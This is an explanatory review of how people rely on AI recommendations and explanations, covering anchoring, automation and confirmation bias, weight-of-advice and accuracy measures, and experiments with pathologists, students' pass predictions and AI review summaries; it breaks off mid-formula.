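# Cognitive biases in how people respond to AI explanations and recommendations, and in how conflicts are resolved

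## How people take advice from an AI system, and when a response counts as biased

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Judges consult risk scores before they set bail, banks screen loan applicants with predictive models, and doctors read scans alongside a program's diagnosis. The person can accept the proposal, reject it, or move part of the way towards it. People's responses often depart systematically from what the available evidence supports. Psychologists call such a departure a cognitive bias, a term that goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on judgment under uncertainty in the 1970s.

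Several biases recur in research on AI advice. Anchoring means giving too much weight to a value or impression met early, and adjusting too little away from it. Confirmation bias means seeking, trusting or interpreting information so that it supports what one already believes. A person with automation bias relies on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and so misses its errors and omissions. People can also accept a recommendation merely because it comes with an explanation. In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people prefer human judgment even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that researchers have found people preferring human advice in some contexts and algorithmic advice in others. These tendencies matter most when there is a conflict to settle, either between a person and the system or between two people who turn to an AI for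 advice or mediation.

### The person, the case and the recommendation

An AI system examines a case, such as an invoice that may be fraudulent, and produces a recommendation, which is the answer, estimate or action it proposes. It may add an explanation, meaning whatever it shows in support of the recommendation. A person looks at the case, the recommendation and any explanation, then decides. De Brito Duarte and Campos (2024), in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, say the outcome is influenced by the person (their expertise, and whether they decide alone or in a group), the task (its difficulty and stakes) and the AI (its accuracy, and the kind of explanation it gives).

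Experiments on this situation use one of two designs. In a concurrent design, the person sees the case and the recommendation together. In a sequential design, the person answers alone, then sees the recommendation and may revise. The sequential design lets researchers observe a change of mind directly, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may anchor on the answer they have just given. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a sequential design, 20 used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Most findings in this field therefore describe non-experts who had already given an answer before they saw the recommendation.

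The explanations themselves vary a good deal:

- A feature-based explanation marks the parts of the case that pushed the system towards its output, such as words in a review or regions of an image.
- An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and how they turned out.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the output, such as the extra income with which a loan applicant would have passed.
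- A written argument gives reasons in prose, and large language models now produce these on demand.
- Some systems set out the reasons for the two likeliest answers side by side.

Many systems also display a confidence figure or their past accuracy. Researchers sometimes count these as explanations and sometimes as a separate aid.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) observes that an explanation computed from the case and the recommendation adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who has both and knows how the system behaves. If such explanations change what real people do, it is because people process information imperfectly, which an explanation can either compensate for or exploit.

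### Reliance and how to measure it

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. All three terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because a person short of time may follow a system they distrust, and a self-confident person may overrule one they trust.

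Acceptance by itself is also weak evidence of influence. If a person had already reached the answer that the system then recommended, their final decision does not show whether the recommendation affected it. This limit, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states explicitly, has led researchers to use separate measures for cases where the person and the system disagree.

Where the answer is a number, such as a price or a risk percentage, reliance comes in degrees. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

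weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone first guesses 30, sees a recommendation of 50 and settles on 40. They moved 10 of the 20 points toward the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means they ignored the recommendation, and a value of 1 means they adopted it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe the measure's well-known flaws in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists. When the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined, so these cases drop out of the analysis. Values can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Someone who responds to the recommendation of 50 by moving from 30 to 20 scores −0.5, and someone who moves from 30 to 60 scores 1.5. Values can be more extreme when the first estimate is close to the advice. With the same recommendation, moving from 49 to 52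 gives a score of 3. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which, according to Rosbach and colleagues, can pull the average towards the middle and hide the size of the effect.

A normalised version avoids out-of-range values by dividing the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice, but it doesn't record the direction of movement. With a first guess of 30 and advice of 50, a person who distrusts the system and moves away to 20 scores 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. A person who partly believes the system and moves to 35 scores 5/(5 + 15), also 0.25.

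Rosbach and colleagues cite work in which people moved on average about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk with an AI system moved on average about 54% of the way. These averages don't show whether people moved too far or not far enough.

### From reliance to accuracy

Many decisions are a plain yes or no. For these, a single identity connects reliance with the quality of the final decisions. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Then

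accuracy = P(agree | AI right) × p + (1 − P(agree | AI wrong)) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the right recommendations the person accepts. The second counts the wrong ones they reject, because rejecting a wrong answer on a yes/no task means choosing the right one.

How often a person follows an AI system's recommendations is a poor measure of how well they use them. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The result depends on which 7 the person accepts, since they could be all 7 correct ones, or all 3 wrong ones and only 4 correct ones.

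| Right recommendations accepted (of 7) | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 3) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 40% |

Now suppose the person cannot tell good recommendations from bad and accepts 70% of each. Expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, which is below the 70% that the system reaches alone. More generally, a person who accepts good and bad recommendations with the same probability A has an expected accuracy of (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A, where p is the system's accuracy. If the system is better than chance, this rises with A and reaches its maximum, p, when the person accepts everything, so someone who cannot spot errors can only lower expected accuracy by rejecting recommendations.

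To be more accurate than the system, a person must reject a greater number of wrong recommendations than right ones. This gets harder as the system improves. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who rejects 5% of its right recommendations loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. They must then catch 45% of its errors to match the AI's accuracy.

The identity also shows why a gain in accuracy can mislead someone evaluating a new explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% when the AI is 70% accurate. With the first, people accept 30% of recommendations instead of 50%, and every recommendation they accept is correct. With the second, they accept 90%, and every rejection is a mistake. Measuring only accuracy would not distinguish the two explanations.

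People's rates of accepting right and wrong advice tend to rise and fall together. In an art task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts received correct AI advice on 19 trials and misleading advice on 5. The misleading advice cut accuracy on those 5 trials from 51% to 34%. Participants who resisted it best tended to do worse on the other 19, with a correlation of −0.42, so much of the apparent resistance to bad advice was probably resistance to advice in general. For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to right and wrong outputs separately. In one of its studies, people given written explanations from a language model accepted right predictions at a high rate and recovered from wrong ones at the lowest rate of any format, although the differences between formats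 were not statistically significant.

### A model of biased weighing

The accuracy identity describes results but not the person's thinking. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) offers a small mathematical model of that thinking, followed by experiments on anchoring. The model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person should revise a belief. For example, an auditor might have to decide whether an invoice is fraudulent. In the odds form of the rule, the auditor multiplies the prior odds of fraud by the strength of the evidence in the invoice and by the strength of the AI's output. Strength here means how many times more likely the evidence or output would be if the invoice were fraudulent than if it were honest. The auditor judges the invoice fraudulent if the product exceeds 1.

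Rastogi and colleagues let each factor carry an exponent:

odds of fraud = (case evidence)^α × (AI output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A person is an ideal Bayesian when all three exponents equal 1. An exponent above 1 exaggerates a factor, one between 0 and 1 weakens it, and an exponent of 0 removes it. Anchoring on the AI's answer corresponds to β greater than 1, and confirmation bias corresponds to γ greater than 1. The exponent α covers selective attention to evidence that suits a favoured conclusion. A negative β represents the weak evidence effect, in which a weak argument for a conclusion pushes people towards the opposite one.

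Suppose the evidence in the invoice is 3:1 against fraud, the prior odds are even, and the AI flags the invoice. If the AI is right on 70% of fraudulent invoices and 70% of honest ones, its flag is worth 7:3 in favour of fraud. With β = 1, the odds of fraud are 1/3 × 7/3 × 1, or 7/9, and the auditor correctly concludes "no fraud". With β = 2, squaring the AI's ratio gives 49/9, which raises the odds to 49/27, about 1.8, and the auditor concludes "fraud". The verdict changes once β passes about 1.3, so a fairly mild exaggeration is enough here.

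Confirmation bias can overturn a verdict in the same way. This time the auditor starts with odds of 2:1 against fraud, the invoice is neutral evidence, and the AI's signal is 4:1 in favour of fraud. With γ = 1, the final odds of fraud are 1/2 × 4 = 2, so the verdict is "fraud". With γ = 3, the prior odds shrink to 1/8 and the final odds are 1/2, so the auditor clears the invoice against the balance of the evidence. The final odds are even at γ = 2, and above that value the auditor clears the invoice.

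Two limits of the model restrict how well a bias can be inferred from a decision. First, the model assumes that the person's perceptions of the case evidence and of the AI's output are independent given the true answer, which is often false. If the system drew its signal from the same invoice that the auditor has just read, part of that signal repeats the auditor's own evidence, and multiplying both in full counts that part twice. The right exponent on the AI would then be below 1. Second, verdicts reveal only the ratios between the exponents. An auditor with β = 2 and the others at 1 reaches the same verdict on every invoice as one with β = 1 and the others at 0.5, so yes/no answers can't show whether an auditor overrates the AI or underrates everything else.

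### When deferring is rational

A person can overrely without being biased. Someone who is right 60% of the time on their own, working with a system that is right 85% of the time, does best to accept every recommendation if nothing in the cases shows where the system will fail. This person will accept a wrong recommendation in 15% of cases, which the usual definitions count as overreliance, yet their judgment never departs from what the evidence supports. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanation research, likewise stresses that reliance must be judged against the relative accuracy of the person and the machine.

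Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with various forms of help from an AI. They calculated that a person who always followed the AI would have looked credulous whenever it was wrong, but would have scored higher than participants did in any of the conditions with a recommendation. An ideal decision-maker who combined the human answers with the AI's would have scored only slightly higher than that person.

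The same reasoning applies to numerical advice. Moving halfway toward the advice is about right when the two estimates are independent and equally accurate. If the system's typical error is half the size of the person's, the system's estimate should get a weight of 0.8 under statistical weighting by precision. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the general practitioners' average weight of 0.54 as a sign of moderate anchoring. It could equally reflect sensible averaging, or even excessive caution, and telling these apart requires comparing the doctors' accuracy with the system's.

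Guo and colleagues trace the confusion to the standard definition of appropriate reliance, which combines forming a correct belief about how often the AI is right with making a good choice in the case at hand given that belief. They instead propose splitting a person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few recommendations overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting them in the wrong cases. They separate the two by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who must accept the same share of recommendations but can choose the best ones. They reanalysed a second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants accepted too many recommendations, but this added very little to their loss. Nearly all of the loss came from failing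 to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which can happen without any distortion in how a person weighs advice.

### What an experiment has to establish

Even when behaviour is clearly suboptimal, it may not reveal its cause. The earlier auditor with β = 2 knows that the AI is right 70% of the time but gives its signal double weight. A second auditor weighs everything correctly but believes that the AI is right about 84% of the time. For the second auditor, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 49:9, the square of the true 7:3, so the two agree on every invoice. Likewise, tripling the weight on prior odds of 2:1 against fraud is indistinguishable from believing that the odds are 8:1 against. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because showing people the system's true track record should correct a false belief but might not correct a distorted weight.

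In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers may attribute poor decisions to bias only if they gave participants enough information for a rational person to work out the best response. Participants need to know the possible answers, how their answers will be scored, and enough about how signals relate to outcomes to estimate probabilities. Researchers must then judge each decision against the best response to that information, so someone who carries an umbrella because rain was forecast has not made an error if the day stays dry.

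Hullman and colleagues illustrate the role of scoring with a traveller who decides whether to book flights that may be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late. Declining loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. Under these scores, the traveller should decline once the chance of delay exceeds about 36%. The traveller should therefore decline a flight that is 60% likely to be on time, even though "on time" is the more likely outcome. A researcher who counted that refusal as underreliance on a correct prediction would be wrong to call it biased, because declining was the best choice.

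When participants have the necessary information, their losses can arise in four ways. They may hold a different prior belief from the one the researchers assumed, misread the display, update their beliefs incorrectly, or choose badly given their updated beliefs. A distorted exponent is an error in updating, while a wrong belief about how often the AI is right is an error in the prior. It is also always possible that participants misunderstood the task.

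Much of the literature falls short of this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decision-making. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants a fully specified problem in at least one condition. The other 29 may still be right, but their participants may have acted reasonably on assumptions the researchers did not share. The criticism also does not rule out findings based on differences between groups. If people who saw explanations accepted more wrong recommendations than people who did not, the explanations changed behaviour, whether or not the change counts as a bias. The standard also requires details that people lack in everyday work. Doctors, for example, are not given a scoring rule for their decisions.

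### Where biases and explanations meet

The main systematic review of this topic is *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* by Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), where XAI stands for explainable AI. From 285 papers, they selected 37 that revealed cognitive biases around explanation systems, and they sorted the connections between biases and explanations into four types. Biases affect how people design explanation methods, and they distort the user studies that test those methods. Explanations reduce some biases and make others worse.

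Brand (2023), summarising the review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives an example of each. People treat explaining as a social exchange, so designers have reason to build interactive tools. In user studies, participants' tastes, background knowledge and change blindness (failing to notice that an image has changed) affect their ratings. Explanations can help by lowering inflated expectations that people hold before they use a system. They can also do harm, because checking an explanation takes effort, and people who avoid the effort rely on it too much or too little.

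The review identified 53 biases, a number that depends on what the underlying studies counted as a bias. In many cases, Bertrand and colleagues preferred the term "heuristics", because a mental shortcut is not always an error. Later reviews have searched more widely. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* started from 26,290 records and included 229 full texts on the mental processes examined in experiments with explanations. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?*, which covers human-computer interaction as a whole, found that computing systems can induce and amplify biases, and that designers can build systems to steer people's behaviour and decisions.

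## Anchoring on the first answer and the first impression

Psychologists first demonstrated anchoring with numbers that were irrelevant to the question. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel provided no information about the answer, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error. An AI system's recommendation usually does provide information, so a person may be right to move towards it, and much of the dispute over anchoring on AI is about this difference.

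### Why people stay near an anchor

There are two main accounts of how anchoring works. In the first, a person starts from the anchor, adjusts away from it and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop too early. Rastogi and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, who argued from their own experiments that mental load and time pressure contribute to stopping too early.

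The second account is selective accessibility, in which the anchor affects which evidence a person recalls and uses. Someone who has just read a prediction that a student will fail may think of the student's absences and overlook the hours of study. In Rastogi and colleagues' Bayesian model, this distorts the weight on the case evidence, while the weight on the AI's output may be sensible.

More time should help a person who stopped adjusting too early, but it may do little for someone who uses it to recall more evidence that supports the anchor. A person's own first answer can also act as an anchor, which complicates designs that ask for it before showing the AI's answer.

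Stopping early can also be a reasonable use of time. Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed this "resource-rational" reading in 2018. Suppose a person starts from an anchor 30 points away from the best answer, and each second of thought removes a tenth of the remaining gap. If they value a second as much as one point of accuracy, they should stop when the gap is down to 10 points, because after that, each second gains them less than a point. If they value a second twice as much, they should stop at 20 points. In both cases their answer leans towards the anchor, even though they have used their time well. The lean should therefore be larger when time is scarcer.

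### More time to disagree

Rastogi and colleagues tested this prediction using an AI's output as the anchor. They recruited 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Each case listed ten facts about a student, such as absences, past failures and the parents' education. The workers practised on 15 cases, and after each guess they saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match that figure. The AI was 66.5% accurate on the pool from which they drew the test cases.

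In the test, workers saw the AI's prediction alongside the student's details. The 36 cases were split into four blocks of nine. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, depending on the block, and the time limits came in random order. They could not move on before the time ran out. Each block included two "probe trials", for which the researchers had flipped a correct prediction of medium difficulty.

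On the probe trials, workers disagreed with the wrong prediction 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% of the time at 25 seconds. A straight line fitted to the results rises by about one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the evidence for an effect of time is fairly weak. On the other 28 cases, disagreement stayed near 10% at every time limit, so more time did not make workers more likely to disagree in general. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on seven of those 28 cases, which means workers missed most of its ordinary errors. Collins finds the 10% figure implausibly low and suspects a mistake in the chart.

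Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time helped people adjust away from the anchor. But the experiment had no group working without the AI, and people can also take in ten facts about a student better in 25 seconds than in 10 seconds. Collins adds that a yes/no answer doesn't show whether someone adjusted. People who accept the AI's prediction unless they notice a clear reason to reject it would also disagree more often when they have longer to look.

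### Giving the time to doubtful cases

If time helps people escape wrong predictions, they should spend it where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for dividing a fixed amount of time. The rule sorts cases by the AI's own confidence, gives high-confidence cases the minimum time and gives low-confidence cases everything that is left:

t_low × P(low confidence) + t_high × P(high confidence) = average time per case

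If half the cases are in each class, the minimum is 10 seconds and the average is 17.5, high-confidence cases get 10 seconds and low-confidence cases get 25. Rastogi and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The second condition is a strong assumption, because it implies that people gain nothing, on average, from reconsidering a high-confidence prediction.

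They then tried the rule on 479 workers doing the same task. They trained the AI without three useful facts (hours of study, hours spent going out with friends, and extra educational support) but showed these to the workers, so that people would have something to add. The test had 40 cases, and the AI's confidence was at least 75% on half of them. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong with low confidence |
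|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time by confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time by confidence, with confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the policies. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, only the group that also saw the confidence label ("low" or "high") did significantly better than the others. Extra time alone made almost no difference, with scores of 37.5% for 25 seconds and 36.4% for 18 seconds, which fits poorly with the first experiment. No group saw the label without the time rule, so the label alone may explain the improvement.

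The rule also had a side effect on workers who got more time on low-confidence cases but saw no label. They agreed with only 84% of the high-confidence predictions, compared with about 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these workers came to distrust the AI because they had a long time to study only its least confident predictions.

The best evidence that the AI's predictions influenced workers is the comparison with people who worked alone. With the same 25 seconds per case, unaided workers correctly answered 61.8% of the cases the AI got wrong with low confidence, while workers who saw the wrong prediction correctly answered 37.5%. Collins accepts that the predictions had this effect but objects to calling it a bias. Anyone who uses advice will do worse when the advice is wrong, and every group with the AI beat the unaided workers on cases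 where it was right. The workers also had good reason to trust the AI, since the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had shown them practice cases consistent with that figure.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 62% of the time alone and makes errors independently of the AI. If the AI is 85% accurate, it is right in about 78% of the cases where the two disagree. At its actual accuracy of 60%, it is right in about 48% of them. Workers who believed the researchers' 85% figure should therefore usually have deferred to the AI when they disagreed with it, unless they had strong evidence in a given case. If they made a mistake, it was holding a false belief about the AI rather than weighing its output badly.

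Collins thinks the usual problem with statistical advice is that people adjust it too much. He reanalysed an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which some participants chose to use a statistical model's forecasts and could change ten of them. Their changes increased the error.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Unlike yes/no answers, numerical estimates can show partial movement towards an anchor. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, over half of them with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Pathologists need this figure because a genetic test works only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If they overestimate the percentage, the test may miss a mutation.

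The experts first assessed 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with predictions from a working AI system that was highly accurate on about half the images and very inaccurate on the rest. The interface also showed the cells the system had detected and some typical examples. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

The AI helped on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To measure how much the experts relied on the system, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression:

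AI-aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

The experts therefore appear to have given the AI nearly as much weight as their own earlier judgment. The weights were 0.57 on their own estimate and 0.41 on the AI's without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. The normalised weight of advice rose similarly, from 0.48 to 0.54.

Reliance also fell with experience, by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale. That puts an expert with more than 15 years' experience about 0.18 below one with less than five, although only two participants were in the lowest group. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Reliance was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the AI-aided estimates, on a five-point scale. The experts gave that rating when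 they submitted their answer, so adopting the AI's figure may have made them more confident, rather than the reverse.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted reversals. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided assessments (7%), an expert who had been correct alone switched to the wrong side, matching an incorrect AI prediction. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side, matching a correct prediction. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the average error in those cases was larger with it, at 27.8 points against 19.4.

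The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

### How much could be ordinary variation?

An expert who reads the same image twice, two weeks apart, will often give two different answers even without AI. Estimates of tumour cell percentage also vary widely between pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues did not include a second unaided round to measure how much each expert's own readings vary, and the round with the AI always came second.

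Variation of this kind can produce reversals by itself. Suppose an image contains 30% tumour cells, and an expert's readings scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 31% of the readings will fall below the 25% threshold. The chance that the first reading is on the correct side and the second on the wrong side is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 21%. If the AI's prediction also falls below 25%, every such pair counts as automation bias, even if the expert never looked at the prediction.

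It can also produce a substantial regression weight on the AI. If the experts ignored the system completely, and each of their readings was the true value plus a fresh random error, the first reading and the AI's prediction would both still help to predict the second reading, because all three are related to the true value. If the first reading and the AI were about equally accurate, and the images differed widely, the regression would give each a weight of a little under one half. The actual weights were 0.55 and 0.44. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown, so the same mechanism could account for some of the shift towards the AI there.

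It also affects a comparison that seems to show the experts recognising good advice. They gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference may reflect skill, but the cases where the AI was closer include a disproportionate number of unlucky first readings. A fresh reading of those cases would tend to land nearer the truth, and so nearer the AI's prediction, even without the AI's help.

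Pure scatter is an extreme assumption, though. An expert who misjudges an image in the same way every time will repeat much of the first error, so an AI that the expert ignored would appear to have less weight. If the experts had simply read the images again without using the AI, their second readings should also have been about as inaccurate as the first. Instead, the mean error fell by 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 with it. Unless practice explains the improvement, the AI did influence the experts. The weight of 0.44 may still overstate that influence, and some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway.

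A second unaided reading would be the best way to find out how many correct first judgments people would reverse without the AI's influence. A cruder check is to count how often a correct first judgment became wrong on images where the AI was right. The AI's prediction is unlikely to have caused those reversals, so they give a rough background rate, as long as these images are about as difficult as the ones the AI got wrong.

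### First impressions of a system

People's first experiences with a system can also weigh too heavily in their opinion of it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using a tool that searches cooking videos. Participants had to find out whether kitchen staff were following a set of policies. They could search for an action, an object and a location, such as washing a carrot in the sink, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. They could also check by watching the videos themselves.

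The researchers wrote some policies to expose the tool's strengths and others to expose its weaknesses. All participants worked through the same policies, but some saw the strengths first and others saw the weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the tool more and made significantly more errors, although they ended up with a more accurate picture of what it could do well. Those who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the tool.

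A good first impression therefore helped people learn what the tool did well but led them to make worse decisions with it. Knowing a system's strengths is evidently different from noticing when it fails. A designer correcting this bias would also have to decide whether it is worse for people to accept wrong results or ignore sound ones, since an early warning about weaknesses may cause them to ignore sound results later.

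However, participants who distrusted the tool early on may have underestimated it because they saw fewer of its successes, rather than because they gave too much weight to their early evidence. Participants chose their own searches, and those who distrusted the tool had less reason to keep testing it. First impressions would still have caused the error, but by changing what evidence people gathered, and showing everyone a balanced sample of results might be enough to remove it.

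Nourani and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that the effect can last. Kim and colleagues found that early errors lowered people's reliance on a system, while later errors lowered it only temporarily. In another experiment by Nourani's group, a bad start significantly reduced trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system.

### When the AI summary comes first

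Online shops and search engines choose what their users see first, often an AI-generated summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on Amazon's summaries of customer reviews. In the experiment, 278 people rated four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments and leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

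On average, people's attitude to a product moved 0.64 points towards the summary on a five-point scale. The size of the shift depended heavily on where the summary appeared and whether it was negative. For a participant with an average prior rating, the fitted model implies the following shifts:

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
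| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Negative summaries may owe part of their advantage to the scale, because people who already like a product have little room to move up.

Customer reviews, by contrast, had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two sources conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews. The experiment shows that an AI summary has much less influence on someone who has already read some reviews, although this comparison of the two sources was an unplanned, exploratory analysis. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the first source anchors people's judgment and that only reviews can displace the anchor. But they measured how far ratings moved immediately after each source appeared. If the summary had been a strong anchor, reviews that came second would probably have moved ratings less than reviews that came first.

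Placement may matter more in real shops than in the experiment, where everyone saw both sources. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow it. A shopper who stops at the summary won't see the reviews that could correct the first impression.

Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a summary can put someone off a product even if they don't find it helpful.

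### Telling excessive weight from reasonable weight

Statistical weighting of numerical advice by precision can also allow for errors that the person and the AI share. Let h be the typical size of a person's errors, a the typical size of the AI's, and r the correlation between them. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the weight on the AI that gives the smallest expected squared error is

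best weight = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

Suppose the person's typical error is 10 points and the AI's is 14. If their errors are independent, the best weight for the AI's answer is about 0.34. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which could easily happen when both use the same information, the best weight is only about 0.19. An average weight of 0.44 would be too high in both cases. If the person's typical error were 14 points and the AI's 10, the best weights would be 0.66 and 0.81, and 0.44 would be too low. Researchers therefore need to know the correlation and the size of both errors before they can call a weight excessive.

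Researchers can also vary something that should make no difference, such as the order in which people see the same material. If two groups have the same information but reach different conclusions, at least one of them has weighed it badly. Researchers still need the correct answer to tell which group did, and whether it gave the first item too much weight or the later ones too little.

The closest equivalent of the rigged wheel would be a recommendation that participants know is worthless. If their answers still moved towards it by more than unaided answers vary when repeated, the excess would be bias. Rastogi and colleagues cite earlier findings that people rely even on algorithms described to them as having low accuracy. The researchers could not test this in their own experiments because they told every participant that the AI was good.

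## Confirmation bias and advice that matches a prior judgment

A person's first answer can keep their later estimates close to it and also change how they treat later information, including an AI system's recommendation and any explanation. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who reviewed research on confirmation bias and described it as pervasive and largely unintentional. The bias is stronger when people are firmly committed to their first belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when the source seems credible, and when people want to reach a particular conclusion. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis, has an unclear scan and consults a well-regarded AI system meets at least three of these conditions.

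### Looking, interpreting and accepting

Confirmation bias can affect which explanations people look at, how they interpret them, and whether they accept the recommendation. A doctor who suspects pneumonia might open an AI tool's panel of arguments for pneumonia but not the one for heart failure. She might read both but interpret an ambiguous shadow as support for pneumonia. Or she might weigh everything fairly until the AI proposes heart failure, and then demand much stronger reasons than she would for pneumonia. The remedy depends on where the bias occurs. Showing both panels by default would help a doctor who would otherwise open only one, but it would do little for a doctor who interprets ambiguous shadows as signs of pneumonia.

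Most experiments measure only whether people accept advice, because that is the easiest step to record. Some of the evidence on how people search for information comes from outside AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 13% of psychiatrists searched mainly for information that supported their preliminary diagnosis. These psychiatrists were more likely than the others to reach a wrong final diagnosis.

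People can also set out to confirm a belief they got from the AI. Physicians in *Do as AI say* often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human. The researchers suggest that the advice may have anchored the physicians and then directed their attention to features consistent with it.

Health Education England's guidance for clinical staff, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, uses "confirmation bias" for uncritically accepting AI output that agrees with a clinician's intuition. It uses "rejection bias" for dismissing output without proper consideration when it contradicts that intuition.

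### How much agreement should count

A person who grows more confident when an AI agrees with them may be reasoning well. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of yes/no questions, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56% of cases and both are wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time.

The value of agreement falls when the two tend to make the same errors. If h is the doctor's accuracy, a the AI's, and w the share of cases in which both are wrong, then

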